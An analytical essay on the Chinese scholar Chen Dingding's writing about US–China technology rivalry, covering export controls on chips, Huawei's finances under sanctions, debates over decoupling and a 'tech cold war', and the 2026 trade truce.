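# Chen Dingding on US–China technology rivalry and decoupling

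## Who Chen Dingding is and what the technology dispute is about

Chen Dingding (陈定定) is a Chinese scholar of international relations, a professor at Jinan University in Guangzhou and president of the Intellisia Institute, a think tank. Chen writes in English about US–China relations. Since 2018 much of Chen's writing has dealt with the dispute over trade and technology: tariffs, the telecoms company Huawei, American limits on chip sales and, most recently, artificial intelligence. Chen holds that the rivalry stems from the two states' relative power and will therefore last, and that the two countries cannot cut all their economic links but are already cutting them in some technologies.

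### Career and publications

Chen writes about Huawei and chips as a foreign policy scholar trained in economics and political science, not engineering. The *Notes on contributors* in a Taylor & Francis volume list a bachelor's degree in international economics from Renmin University of China and a doctorate in political science from the University of Chicago. They also describe Chen as an assistant professor at the University of Macau, a post Chen held before the one at Jinan. The Global Public Policy Institute (GPPi), a Berlin think tank where Chen is a non-resident fellow, lists Chen's research fields as Chinese foreign policy, international relations theory, human rights and public opinion. GPPi's *Dingding Chen* also lists academic journals that have published Chen's work, including *International Security* and *The Washington Quarterly*.

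Chen founded the Intellisia Institute (海国图智研究院), which *The Diplomat*'s author page, *Dingding Chen*, describes as an independent think tank on international affairs. *The Diplomat*, a magazine on Asian politics for a general readership, has carried most of Chen's English commentary. It lists roughly 160 articles by Chen, some from well before the trade war. In September 2015, for example, it ran a sceptical column by Chen on Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington. Chen seems to have been more hopeful about trade that year. GPPi's *Publications by Dingding Chen* includes a June 2015 commentary titled "Economic Interdependence Underpins Peace Between China and the US".

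Chen began writing about the trade war in 2018 and did so often in 2019. In January 2019, Chen and Hu Junyang assessed the tariff truce then in force. In March, Chen and Hengyi Yang wrote about AI's place in China's "Two Sessions", the annual meetings of its legislature and main advisory body. Chen's article on Huawei's prospects as a global technology leader appeared in The Diplomat on 2 May 2019, two weeks before the US government put the company on a trade blacklist. By August, Chen was writing that Donald Trump was far from winning the trade war.

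Chen's expectations then shifted somewhat. In June 2020 Chen forecast in The Diplomat that a US–China détente would come in 2021, because COVID-19 would turn the United States inward. That November, after Joe Biden's election, Chen wrote that the rivalry would last and that the new administration could at best stabilise it. In May 2021 Chen and Ge Jianhao found no major change in Biden's China policy so far, though they still had some hope. The articles from the next year or so are gloomier about trade and technology. In October 2021, writing about the release of Meng Wanzhou, the Huawei executive whom Canada had arrested in 2018 at American request, Chen expected some short-term warming but a tough long-term contest over technology. In May 2022 Chen and Wang Lei used Huawei as a case study of how far American pressure on Chinese technology could go, and in July 2022 Zhu Xinrong and Chen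 judged that the trade conflict would last a long time.

Chen co-wrote 22 of the 34 articles that The Diplomat lists under his name between January 2019 and July 2022, seven of them with Hu Junyang. The views in a joint article belong to everyone who signed it, and the articles don't show who wrote which part. Chen wrote the détente forecast and the 2019 Huawei article alone, but he co-wrote the 2022 article on technology competition.

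The 2025 text on AI, *Divergence without divorce*, is also joint work, written with Chen Yingfan, a research fellow at Intellisia. Chen and Chen (2025) propose that the two countries protect a few sensitive areas and keep most of their other technology links under agreed rules. *China Daily*, a state-owned newspaper, published the article in its global edition on 28 August 2025. According to its author note, the two wrote it for China Watch, a think tank run by the newspaper. No statement by Chen Dingding from 2026 has been found in English or Chinese, and the latest text found dates from August 2025.

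### From tariffs to export controls

The dispute opened with tariffs, but technology was part of it from the start. In March 2018 the US Trade Representative reported that China was pressing foreign companies to hand over technology in return for access to its market. The Trump administration cited this when it imposed a 25 per cent tariff on $34 billion of Chinese goods in July. China retaliated the same day against a similar value of American goods, and by late September the new US tariffs covered about $250 billion of imports.

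A tariff makes foreign goods more expensive, while an export control is a government rule that a product or technology may be sold abroad only with a licence, or not at all. The case of ZTE, a Chinese maker of phones and network equipment, showed in 2018 how much damage such a rule could do. In 2017 ZTE had pleaded guilty to illegally shipping American equipment to Iran. In April 2018 the US Commerce Department found that the company had lied about disciplining the staff responsible, and barred American firms from supplying it for seven years. ZTE relied on American chips and software, and within a month it had stopped its main operations. Commerce lifted the ban in July, after ZTE agreed to pay a $1 billion fine, place another $400 million in escrow and replace its board. The episode showed Beijing how dependent a large Chinese company could be on American parts, and suggested that such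 measures were open to bargaining.

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security writes and administers the American export rules for commercial goods that also have military uses. Whether a sale needs a licence depends on the item, its destination, the recipient and how the recipient will use it. Exporters apply to the bureau for a licence, and officials from the Commerce, Defense, State and Energy departments can review the application. The rules usually set out in advance how officials will treat such requests. Under a "presumption of denial", for example, they refuse unless the applicant gives a strong reason to approve.

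The part of this system that matters most for Huawei is the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations to which suppliers may sell controlled US goods and technology only with a licence. A committee from several departments adds names by majority vote but must agree unanimously to remove them. A component that an American firm could ship to most buyers in China without a licence may need one if the buyer is on the list. Listing does not freeze a company's assets or forbid it to sell its own products, and the legal duty falls on the supplier.

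The Commerce Department added Huawei to the list in May 2019, citing the company's alleged breaches of American sanctions on Iran, and then repeatedly tightened the restrictions. According to the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, the tighter rules cut Huawei off from American chips, chip-design software and chipmaking equipment. This effectively shut it out of the 5G phone market until 2023, when it returned with a Chinese-made chip.

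### How American rules reach factories abroad

The May 2019 listing left a large gap. Huawei designed many of its own chips and had them made in Taiwan by TSMC, the world's leading contract chipmaker, so the chips did not appear to be American exports.

Commerce closed the gap in 2020 by extending its foreign direct product rule. Suppose a Chinese company sends a processor design to a factory in Taiwan, which makes and tests the chip on machines from several countries, including the United States. The chip falls under US export law if it was made with American technology, software or equipment that the rule specifies and is going to a customer or use that the rule covers. The factory then needs a US licence to ship it, even though neither the seller nor the buyer is American and the chip never passes through the United States. A foreign chipmaker that ignored the rule would risk penalties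 and, worse, losing the American machines and servicing it needs to run its plant.

This works because few countries make the tools. Time magazine estimates that the United States, Japan and the Netherlands together supply roughly 90 per cent of the equipment in the world's chip factories. Almost every advanced plant needs American machines, and a Chinese company that wanted to avoid them would have to rely mainly on suppliers in Japan and the Netherlands, both American allies.

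On 7 October 2022 the Biden administration applied this reach to China as a whole. The ZTE and Huawei measures had each named a company, but the October rules set technical thresholds. Sellers now needed a licence to supply any customer in China with chips above a certain computing power and data-transfer speed, or to supply equipment to factories there that made chips beyond a certain level of sophistication. American citizens and residents also needed permission to help such factories. The Associated Press (2023) reported that the rules were meant to counter military uses of the chips, including hypersonic missiles and artificial intelligence. CSIS's *Balancing the Ledger* describes a broader policy, meant to last five years or longer, of limiting China's access to the most advanced chips and the tools to make them. American officials defended the breadth by saying that Beijing diverts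 civilian technology to military projects and surveillance.

Immediately after the US rules took effect, Taiwan's TSMC suspended production of two Chinese-designed AI chips that reportedly could outperform Nvidia's A100, then a standard processor for training AI models, according to China-US Focus, a website on relations between the two countries. Japan and the Netherlands announced their own controls on chipmaking equipment in March 2023. When Washington revised its rules that October, partly to stop buyers from evading them through third countries, Goujon and Kleinhans (2023) wrote in *All In* that the United States was asserting itself as the "de facto regulator" of the world's chip industry. China's Commerce Ministry called the revised controls improper and asked for their removal.

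Accounts of the October rules often confuse controls with a ban, however. Time, for example, concluded that China could buy neither American chips nor the equipment to make its own. *Tech War or Phony War* (Fuller, 2023) found that the licensing of chipmaking equipment was "surprisingly loose" after October 2022. Fuller reported that China had made little headway in replacing the critical American, Dutch and Japanese machines, yet its advanced chipmaking had suffered less than observers first expected. Fuller's account is the better guide to the rules in practice because it covers licensing decisions as well as the text. It also makes it harder to judge whether export controls "work", because a disappointing result may come from lenient officials as easily as from Chinese ingenuity.

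U.S. pressure continued after Biden. The introduction to Guancha's *The Evolution of U.S. Technology Policy toward China* (2026), a Chinese interview with the Fudan University scholar Cai Cuihong, describes a single continuing campaign. It runs from Huawei's listing through Biden's "small yard, high fence" (tight controls around a limited set of technologies) to reports that the second Trump administration has considered banning Chinese AI models outright. American officials would dispute the motive this account gives them, but the continuity across three administrations is harder to deny and is one of the main facts an explanation of the rivalry has to cover.

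### "Decoupling" and "tech cold war"

Decoupling means cutting trade, investment, research and supply links between two economies. People use the word for both a policy and its result, which causes a lot of confusion because trade can continue under severe government rules, and companies can leave without being required to. According to China-US Focus, the computer maker Dell announced plans in January 2023 to stop using Chinese-made chips by 2024 and to move about half its production out of China. Dell's move and TSMC's suspension both reduced links between the two economies, but TSMC was responding to a regulation, while Dell was trying to limit its risk.

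The effect of the controls is also hard to measure. China-US Focus reports that China's chip imports fell by 27 per cent in the first two months of 2023 compared with a year earlier, and its chip output by 17 per cent. The controls probably account for some of this apparent decoupling, but the chip industry was in a worldwide slump at the time, so these figures don't show how much.

Decoupling also varies in scope. Full decoupling would end nearly all links, while partial decoupling is confined to certain fields, such as advanced chips, and lets other trade continue. Chinese scholars were drawing this distinction before the October 2022 rules. In *塑造大国竞争的工具* ("Shaping the tools of great-power competition"), Yin and Liu (2021) argued that the Biden administration had rejected full technological decoupling as neither reasonable nor effective. They believed it had chosen selective decoupling,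 coordinated with allies through technology-transfer reviews, investment screening and common technical standards. Their term "selective" is close to "partial" here, but also suggests that the fields are chosen deliberately.

The stronger term "tech cold war" refers to the idea that the United States and China are forming two closed, hostile technology blocs, each with its own suppliers and standards, and that other countries are under pressure to join one. The phrase comes from the Cold War between the United States and the Soviet Union, whose economies had few ties.

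Danilin writes in *米中テック戦争* ("The US–China tech war") that some experts coined the term "tech war" by analogy with the trade war of 2018. He thinks "digital war" might fit better, because so much of the friction concerns chips, telecoms equipment, software and computing. Some Chinese scholarship takes the comparison with war further. In *美国对华科技竞争“战争化”策略* ("America's 'war-like' strategy in technology competition with China"), Cai and Wang (2025) count export controls, investment screening, market barriers, limits on scientific exchange and technology alliances among the American weapons, and compare their use to the military strategies of attrition, denial, punishment and risk.

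A tech war in this sense describes how two governments treat each other. It can go on for years between economies that still trade heavily, so even plentiful evidence of American or Chinese hostility does not by itself establish a tech cold war. That would require the links between the two economies to be closing across most of technology and other countries to be taking sides.

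## Is the rivalry structural, and is it a cold war?

Chen came to the structural explanation gradually. In 2018 he blamed particular policies and a change of opinion in Washington. By late 2020 he was pointing to the balance of power, and in October 2021 he called structural factors the true cause of worsening relations. A structural cause is rooted in relative power, so it outlasts any one leader, whereas a dispute over policy can end when the policy changes.

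### From trade policy to the balance of power

Chen gave the early version of his view in July 2018, the month of the first large tariffs, on a podcast with Paul Haenle, a former White House adviser on China. According to ChinaFile's *U.S.-China Tensions over Trade and Technology*, Chen attributed the tensions to the Trump administration's trade policies and a growing American consensus that the whole approach to China needed rethinking. He also saw a real dispute over industrial policy, or state support for chosen industries. Beijing considered it a legitimate way to promote growth, while Washington wanted markets to lead. Chen and Haenle agreed that without a clear line between state and market, plans such as Made in China 2025, Beijing's programme for advanced manufacturing, would keep causing friction. None of this is structural in the strict sense, because governments can negotiate over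 subsidies and a consensus can shift.

The following May, Chen rejected two grand theories of the rivalry. Kiron Skinner, the State Department's head of policy planning, had remarked that China was "not Caucasian" and seemed to be preparing for a contest between civilisations. Chen and Hu Junyang replied in *No, There Is No US-China 'Clash of Civilizations'* (2019) that conflicts come from national interests. They gave the example of the Cold War, when Washington courted communist China against the communist Soviet Union. They also rejected the "Thucydides trap", the idea that a rising power and an established one tend towards war. They considered it an interpretation rather than a fact, and attributed its popularity partly to the reach of American and Western media.

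The Thucydides trap is probably the best-known structural theory of the rivalry, so Chen was then doubting the kind of explanation he later adopted. He and Hu put more weight on distrust. They wrote that younger American officials had no memory of a poor and weak China, and that China had little practice in explaining its intentions. They recommended better communication, which would make little sense as a remedy if the balance of power were the cause.

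In June 2020, Chen used a structural argument to support a hopeful forecast. In the COVID-19 part of *Why a US-China Détente Is Coming in 2021* (2020), he drew on what he called "comparative structural power theory" to argue that China needed at least ten more years to match the United States, while Washington could not crush China alone and its allies were too busy with the pandemic to help. He expected a deadlock in which tension would rise and fall like the business cycle. In the part on Biden, he added that a Biden presidency would bring a calmer leader, more pragmatic advisers and urgent problems at home. He concluded that American "economic and technological suppression" of China was bound to weaken considerably, even though competition in high technology would grow fiercer.

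Maxime Chervaux, who teaches American politics at the University of Paris 8, disagreed within days. His *A US-China Détente in 2021* (2020) argued that Chen had relied too much on economics and that American domestic politics ruled out a détente. Two-thirds of Americans viewed China negatively, up from 47 per cent in 2017. Biden was attacking Trump for weak action on China, and Republicans looking ahead to the 2024 election were competing to sound tough. Chervaux's forecast proved more accurate than Chen's, and his explanation did not rely on relative power.

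After the election Chen moved towards a harder view. He and Hu wrote in *How Should President-Elect Joe Biden Address the US-China Competition?* (2020) that economic and scientific cooperation could not return to its earlier state and that some decoupling would happen. They asked for renewed dialogue, stronger crisis management and some thought about how the two countries could compete and still coexist. They wrote that the trends against these proposals were "structural and attitudinal".

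Chen makes his clearest structural argument in a set of slides, *US Presidential Election and Sino-US Relations*, where he states that strategic competition will last because the balance of power between the two countries is changing. The slides are undated, but they list Lael Brainard as the candidate for Treasury secretary, so he probably made them before Biden chose Janet Yellen in late November 2020. Chen expects "significant easing in the short term", but also expects Washington to keep trying to decouple by cracking down on Chinese high-tech companies.

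In the slides, Chen uses much the same theory as in his June forecast but reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. In June he looked at the size of the power gap, which was large enough to keep both sides cautious, whereas in the slides he looked at how the gap was changing. Since the argument can support either forecast, it needs a rule for deciding which of these matters more, and Chen does not supply one.

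### The Meng Wanzhou article

Chen made his fullest argument after the Huawei executive Meng Wanzhou returned to China in September 2021. She had been detained for more than 1,000 days and was released under a deal with the US Justice Department, pleading not guilty and paying no fine. China released two Canadians, Michael Spavor and Michael Kovrig, the same day, though the White House denied any link. Xi Jinping had personally raised Meng's case in a call with Biden that month. In *What Does Meng Wanzhou's Release Mean for China-US Relations?* (2021), Chen asked whether relations would now improve and gave three reasons for caution.

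The first was technology, where Chen expected American pressure on Huawei to grow, with the Treasury, State and Commerce departments all taking part. He thought the Biden administration was "much smarter" than Trump's in using diplomatic, legal and moral weapons. He suggested that relations would not be stable as long as Washington kept thwarting China's technological ambitions.

Chen wrote that in about eight months Biden had not changed a single China policy that Trump had started. Chen acknowledged small improvements, such as student visas and a milder tone, but said that tariffs, strategic competition and security pressure remained and might get worse. He inferred from this that structural factors were the true cause of the rivalry.

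His last reason was that the two governments lacked common understandings in almost every field, even climate change, where their interests aligned. China was short of electricity at the time, and some critics blamed an overly fast move away from coal. Chen saw this as a sign that differences in economic development hinder cooperation.

The structural claim rests on continuity between Trump and Biden, two very different presidents. That continuity is decent evidence against blaming Trump personally, but it does not show that the balance of power was responsible. Chen also offers two other explanations. One is that Biden feared Republican attacks in the 2022 midterm elections, so toughness on China was a rational defence. The other is that people inside the administration believed China wanted to displace the United States as global leader and had to be stopped before it was too late. The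 first explanation is about domestic politics. The second is closer to a structural one, since officials are more likely to fear a rival that is catching up, but their beliefs can be mistaken, and new officials can hold different ones. Chen leaves the matter open, writing "whatever the real reason".

To make the argument properly structural, Chen would have to show that American fears followed China's growth and not, say, the turnover of officials he had described in 2019, but the article contains no figures on relative power. Later events did help his case, because fear of one election cannot explain everything Washington did. The broad chip controls of October 2022 came a month before the midterms, as the electoral explanation would predict, but Washington tightened them a year later and kept up the pressure after Biden left office.

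Chen's failed forecast is better evidence for his later view than anything in the article. In June 2020 he expected Biden's temperament, advisers and domestic priorities to soften policy on Chinese technology. Biden won, brought in experienced advisers and faced a pandemic at home, but by October 2021 Chen could not find one changed policy. Since the policy stayed the same under a new leader, the leader was probably not its main cause. Chen called the continuity "a bit surprising" but did not mention his own prediction, writing only that "many" had expected relations to warm. He had correctly predicted that high-tech competition would intensify, but he was wrong that Washington would struggle to find partners, as the Japanese and Dutch controls of 2023 showed.

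Chen closes the article by denying that a cold war is coming, because "neither side has appetite for that". (The printed sentence lacks a "not", but the context makes his meaning clear.) This is a weak reason, because two governments can end up in a cold war that neither wants, and Chen has just described an administration in which some believe China must be stopped "at all costs". He and Hu gave a better reason in November 2020, which was finance. Foreign holdings of Chinese shares and bonds had grown from 744 billion yuan in 2013 to 4.2 trillion in early 2020, even during the tariff war, and American banks were expanding in China. The Soviet Union had no comparable ties with Wall Street, although the figures for holdings cover all foreign investors, not just Americans.

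The phrase "tech cold war" does not appear in any text by Chen that has been found. In 2020 and 2021 he used the terms "tech competition", "suppression" and "economic coercion".

### Chinese scholars who go further

Wang Wen, executive dean of the Chongyang Institute for Financial Studies at Renmin University in Beijing, thinks a cold war in technology has already begun. In *Global Technology Competition Enters the "High-Tech Cold War Era"* (2024), he notes that governments now treat technology as the basis of national security, and that the United States, Japan, the EU and Germany have all written it into their security strategies. He calls this a cold war because Washington organises other countries against China. He cites the US–EU Trade and Technology Council, which met four times between September 2021 and May 2023, and the "Chip 4" grouping of the United States, Japan, South Korea and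 Taiwan. He also cites "friend-shoring", the policy of moving supply chains to friendly countries, and Biden's August 2023 order restricting American investment in Chinese chips, quantum technology and AI. He thinks this resembles the old logic of dividing the world into two camps and trying to defeat the other.

This case is stronger than Chen's brief denial allows, because it rests on what governments have built rather than what they have an appetite for. But it is better evidence of one camp than of two. Wang Wen counts the EU's plans for "technological sovereignty" as part of the Western effort, although a sovereign Europe would also depend less on the United States. He also quotes the consultancy Eurasia Group as saying that the contest could acquire a cold war atmosphere if Chinese technology came to dominate Asia and Africa while remaining isolated from the West. Eurasia Group is describing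 a possible future, and Wang himself advises China to keep recruiting foreign talent and cooperating across borders.

Cai and Wang, whose 2025 article compares American technology policy to war, supply the theory and numbers that Chen's article lacks. They draw on power transition theory, which holds that a major war is most likely when a dissatisfied challenger nears the strength of the leading state. They also use the idea of preventive war, in which the leading state strikes first to keep its advantage. China's GDP rose from about 40 per cent of America's in 2010 to 64 per cent in 2023, and its annual patent applications rose from 391,000 to nearly 1.7 million, while America's rose only from 490,000 to 598,000. Cai and Wang then sort American measures by the military strategy each one resembles. For example, export controls count as denial because they remove the means to compete, and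 closing the American market to Chinese firms counts as punishment because it inflicts losses for continuing to compete.

The classification shows how measures from separate agencies can work together, but it is less convincing as evidence of a war. A government that wanted only to protect military technology would also use export controls and screen investments, so these tools alone are not evidence of a broader aim. The GDP comparison also fits poorly with the timing of US policy. On the World Bank's figures, China's GDP peaked at about three-quarters of America's in 2021, and the ratio was falling, partly because of the strong dollar, when Washington introduced its broadest chip controls. American officials may have feared where China was heading in the long run, but policy did not simply track the size of the economies.

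Chen uses different terms from these scholars, but like them he attributes the rivalry to changing power and thinks Washington wants to destroy or at least slow China's technological rise. They differ over how far the conflict spreads. Cai and Wang argue that the technology war spills over into trade, investment, diplomacy and student exchange, though they still see room for cooperation and note that the two governments renewed their science and technology agreement in December 2024. Wang Wen expects other countries to divide into camps. If Chen is right, the two governments should be able to fight over chips for years while other business continues and most third countries deal with both.

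### The truce and the chip rules of 2026

That is roughly what happened in 2026, when relations between the two leaders warmed and the chip dispute got worse. Trump and Xi had reached a trade truce in Busan, South Korea, in late 2025, and met three times between May and November 2026. On 23 September, the day before the second meeting, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that the truce would run to 10 January 2027 instead of expiring in November, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026). The two sides also agreed to cut tariffs on $30 billion of goods (The National, *China and US agree to tariff cuts on $30 billion in goods*, 2026) and to hold a dialogue on AI. Technology competition remained unresolved, according to ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026).

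On 16 November, two days before Trump arrived in Shenzhen for the third meeting, the Commerce Department issued rules that ABC News describes as limits on remote access to advanced American chips (*Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*, 2026). Beijing said the rules violated the leaders' understandings and warned of countermeasures, but Xi still greeted Trump at the airport with a hug. On 24 November, China extended its suspension of a ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, and soon afterwards a subsidiary of China Southern Airlines agreed to buy 50 Boeing jets.

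In *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026), Zhao Minghao of Fudan University told The Straits Times that Beijing was compartmentalising, keeping the chip dispute apart from the truce and reserving the option to escalate. This fits Chen's view much better than the idea of a tech cold war. But Beijing's choice to compartmentalise is recent. In December 2024 China imposed the mineral ban to retaliate for American chip curbs, and it makes 99 per cent of the world's primary low-purity gallium. Wang Wen could also point out that the November rules cover data centres that serve Chinese companies, which puts pressure on operators in other countries to choose their customers.

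The same events give mixed support to the structural explanation. Zhu Feng of Nanjing University, quoted in China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026), said summits would not change America's basic choice to compete with China. In the same article, the economist Alicia Garcia Herrero said officials in Beijing thought divisions inside the Trump administration had helped drive the new curbs. *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026), from ChinaTechNews.com, describes such divisions over chip sales abroad. The rules followed a Republican defeat in the midterms and a scandal around Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, both of which strengthened the hawks. Trump then lobbied for Huang's return, although Huang is a leading advocate of chip sales to China.

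Xi also has domestic reasons for restraint, with a party leadership congress due in 2027. *Three potential pathways for US-China relations under Trump*, from the Brookings Institution, rates continued "relative strategic calm" as the most likely course because it serves both leaders' larger objectives. The balance of power may explain why chip controls stayed in place through three friendly meetings, but the timing of the rules and the mildness of China's response had more to do with domestic politics in both countries.

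The truce and the mineral suspension both expire on 10 January 2027, days after a new Congress takes office. Democrats in that Congress are expected to press for stricter chip controls. If Beijing responds to further curbs by cutting off minerals again, the dispute will have spilled over in the way Cai and Wang describe.

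## Huawei, chips and the claim that decoupling will stay partial

Chen argued in 2022 that decoupling would stay partial, mainly on the evidence that Huawei had survived the American sanctions and US–China trade was still growing. Huawei has since regained almost all its lost sales, but its 2021 accounts support a narrower conclusion than Chen drew from them, and the trade figures have changed a lot.

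### Huawei before the sanctions

In *Huawei's Long Road to Global Tech Leadership*, published in The Diplomat in May 2019, Chen thought Huawei had a good chance of leading the world in technology but a long way to go. He gave much of the credit to research, on which the company spent more than 10 per cent of its revenue every year. (He put its research staff at just over 8,000, or 45 per cent of the workforce, but the 8,000 must be a slip for 80,000.) He expected this spending to keep quality high and costs low, and noted that Huawei had signed preliminary 5G agreements with operators in at least eight European countries.

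Chen also praised Huawei's employee ownership, which he believed kept the company independent and gave staff a reason to work hard and keep an eye on management. He recommended the model to China's state-owned firms. The employees' ownership is indirect. According to Huawei's *Annual Report 2021*, the company has two shareholders: its founder, Ren Zhengfei, and a union that runs the share scheme for about 131,500 current and retired employees.

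The main weakness Chen named was a shortage of managers with international experience, especially in law, intellectual property and negotiation. He also warned of market barriers, trade discrimination and disputes over technical standards. These are mostly obstacles to selling abroad. Chen did not mention that Huawei relied on American software and on foreign factories for its chips, although the ZTE case had exposed that danger a year earlier. Washington began cutting off Huawei's supplies two weeks after Chen's comments.

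### The argument of 2022

The Commerce Department put Huawei on the Entity List in May 2019 and then tightened the sanctions in steps. The May 2020 extension of the foreign direct product rule covered only chips that Huawei had designed. In August the department extended the rule to other companies' chips, which stopped Huawei from buying substitutes. It also listed another 38 Huawei affiliates in 21 countries. Chen and Wang Lei (2022), in *Where Is China-US Technology Competition Going?*, describe a further regulation on 15 September 2020, but that was when the grace period for existing orders had run out.

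Huawei's revenue fell from 891.4 billion yuan in 2020 to 636.8 billion in 2021, while its net profit rose from 64.6 billion to 113.7 billion. Chen and Wang took the profit as a sign that the United States had failed to suppress the company completely. They credited Huawei's research and its moves into cloud computing, solar inverters and car parts. For inverters and cars, Huawei could make the chips it needed or buy them without American permission.

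They concluded that Huawei's resilience reflected the resilience of the whole economic relationship between China and the United States. In their view, the two countries depended on each other too much to decouple completely, but some decoupling in specific fields was certain because Washington now saw China as a rival.

Huawei's survival doesn't show that decoupling between the two economies will stay partial. A firm can survive sanctions by finding Chinese suppliers and moving into products that need no American chips, but its survival is then a result of decoupling. Huawei's inverters are an example. Huawei's survival would support Chen and Wang's conclusion only if the company depended on American parts to survive.

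Their argument about American suppliers is stronger. Export controls cost these companies sales, so the companies lobbied against the controls, and the Commerce Department responded with temporary permissions and licences for some shipments to Huawei. If the same thing happens whenever Washington extends controls to a new field, some American firms will always have a reason to push back. That would tend to keep decoupling partial whatever happened to Huawei.

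### Huawei's profit without the asset sales

Chen and Wang don't mention that Huawei sold two large businesses in 2021: Honor, its cheaper phone brand, and xFusion, which made servers. That year's profit included the gain from these sales.

| Billion yuan | 2020 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 891.4 | 636.8 |
| Profit before tax | 72.3 | 121.9 |
| Gain from selling businesses | 0.6 | 57.4 |
| Profit before tax, without that gain | 71.7 | 64.5 |
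| The same, as a share of revenue | 8.0% | 10.1% |

Without the sales, profit before tax fell by 10 per cent. Huawei doesn't say how much tax it paid on them, but its total tax bill was only 8.2 billion yuan, so net profit without the sales was very unlikely to have been higher than in 2020. Huawei listed the sales first among its reasons for the increase. The sanctions also led to the larger sale. Li (2022) reported in *Huawei Logs First Annual Revenue Drop* that Huawei sold Honor because it could no longer buy the American technology it needed. Chen and Wang therefore counted some of the damage from sanctions as evidence of resilience.

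Some of their other figures have similar problems. The record 142.7 billion yuan in research spending was only 0.5 per cent more than in 2020, and its share of revenue rose from 15.9 to 22.4 per cent mainly because revenue had fallen sharply. Chen and Wang also seem to attribute sales of 243.4 billion yuan to Huawei's digital services for cities and companies. In Huawei's accounts, that is the revenue of the consumer division, which sells phones and had just lost half its sales.

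The rest of the argument still has some merit. Huawei's margin improved even though its sales fell, and its revenue from telecoms operators fell by only 7 per cent. The sanctions wrecked its phone business but not most of its other businesses, so a large, varied company can evidently survive the loss of advanced chips.

But people who think export controls work can also cite Huawei. Revenue at HiSilicon, its chip design arm, fell by 81 per cent in 2021, from $8.2 billion to $1.5 billion, which the research firm Gartner (2022) called a direct result of the sanctions. Axios' *Huawei sanctions snarled chip supply chains* (2021) cites estimates that Huawei's share of the world phone market fell from 17 per cent in March 2020 to 2 per cent in September 2021. Some of that fall came from the loss of Honor, which the sanctions had also caused. If Washington's aim was to remove Huawei as a leading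 phone maker, it succeeded for about three years.

### American chip sales and the wider trade

Chen and Wang also cited trade as evidence. US–China trade reached a record $755.6 billion in 2021, up nearly 30 per cent in a year, and American goods exports to China rose by 21 per cent to $149.2 billion. Total trade is a poor measure of decoupling in technology because it includes goods such as soybeans and toys. The year 2021 was also unusual. People were buying computers to work and study from home, and American imports of Chinese electronics rose by $22.4 billion, according to *Electronic Products*, a review by the US International Trade Commission.

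Their figure for chips is more relevant. Sixteen American chip and related companies, including Qualcomm, Intel and Nvidia, exported $32 billion more to China in 2021 than in 2019, an increase of 46 per cent. Chen and Wang cite this as a sign of how many licences Washington was granting.

The percentages imply sales of about $70 billion in 2019 and $102 billion in 2021. But the United States exported only $32.4 billion of domestically made chips worldwide in 2021, according to the USITC. The larger figures must therefore be the companies' revenue from customers in China, much of it for chips made in Taiwan and elsewhere. They are relevant as a measure of how much Chinese buyers relied on American companies, but they are not American exports in the usual sense.

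Most of the increase can be explained by growth in the whole chip market. World chip sales rose by 35 per cent over the same two years, from $412 billion to $556 billion, according to industry figures in the trade publication Fierce Electronics. At that rate, the 16 companies would have gained about $24 billion, or three-quarters of the increase. Some of the market's growth came from higher prices caused by the 2021 chip shortage.

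That leaves about $8 billion. Stockpiling explains some of it, since the USITC reports that Huawei and SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, built up stocks to protect themselves from sanctions. But Huawei had to do most of its buying before the rules took full effect in September 2020, so its stockpiling should have raised the 2020 figures more than the 2021 figures.

Huawei's collapse probably explains more of the growth. According to an earlier Gartner release (2022), other Chinese phone brands took Huawei's customers, which increased sales at Qualcomm and its Taiwanese rival MediaTek. Huawei had used its own processors in many of its phones, while the other brands bought theirs. The sanctions therefore probably made China buy more American chips for a while. This supports Chen and Wang's claim of interdependence, but not their suggestion that licences caused the growth.

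The overall trade figures no longer support their argument. US imports from China fell by nearly 30 per cent in 2025, to $308 billion, according to Lazzaro (2026) of S&P Global. Bloomberg's *Trump's Tariffs Send US Trade Deficit With China to 21-Year Low* (2026) puts the American trade deficit with China at about $202 billion. Together these figures imply American exports of roughly $106 billion, well below the 2021 level. Chinese customs recorded a smaller fall in exports to the United States, of 20 per cent to $420 billion, according to Ara's *China ends 2025 with a trade surplus*. The two governments clearly count differently, but both recorded a steep drop.

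Tariffs caused most of this drop, which went far beyond technology. Trade has recovered a little under the truce. In the first ten months of 2026, China's trade with the United States grew by 6.3 per cent, but its total trade grew by 20 per cent, according to Xinhua's *China's foreign trade growth picks up pace in first 10 months* (2026).

The South China Morning Post reported that six of the ten American companies with the highest revenue in China in 2025 were in the chip industry, and that four of those six were growing. Chen had expected decoupling in advanced technology and continued trade in other fields. In 2025, however, ordinary trade shrank sharply, while some of the companies most exposed to export controls did well. Decoupling has remained partial, but it has spread beyond advanced technology.

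### Other Chinese scholars on decoupling

Others shared Chen's expectation of a limited separation. Hoyle's *Mind the Gap* (2021) surveyed articles on decoupling in mainland Chinese journals, whose contributors write within the limits of what the Chinese state permits. Almost all the writers thought that the United States had started decoupling to contain China. They disagreed about how far it would go, and the later articles were more pessimistic. A 2017 article had put the chance of a large trade war in Trump's first term below 5 per cent.

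Some of these scholars gave reasons that Chen and Wang Lei did not. Li Zheng argued that decoupling would hurt American innovation, which depends on being open to foreign technology, workers and money. Zhu Caihua thought that decades of profitable cooperation had made full decoupling almost impossible. Zheng Yu was less worried about separation, expecting it to harm some Chinese firms at first but help China replace imports in the long run. If Zheng is right, interdependence does less to prevent decoupling than Chen assumes, since one side may come to see an advantage in ending it.

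Hoyle also cites a Chinese-language paper that Chen wrote with Wang You in 2018, which complicates the account of Chen's gradual turn to structural explanations. Chen and Wang already called the changing balance of strength a "fundamental factor" in the growing competition. They defined decoupling more broadly than Chen later did, including political estrangement and weaker strategic cooperation, and thought that strategic decoupling was beginning. The paper appeared in the journal's seventh issue that year, around the time Chen was telling an English-speaking audience about Trump's trade policies. The later change in his English writing may therefore partly reflect a change in what he chose to stress for foreign readers.

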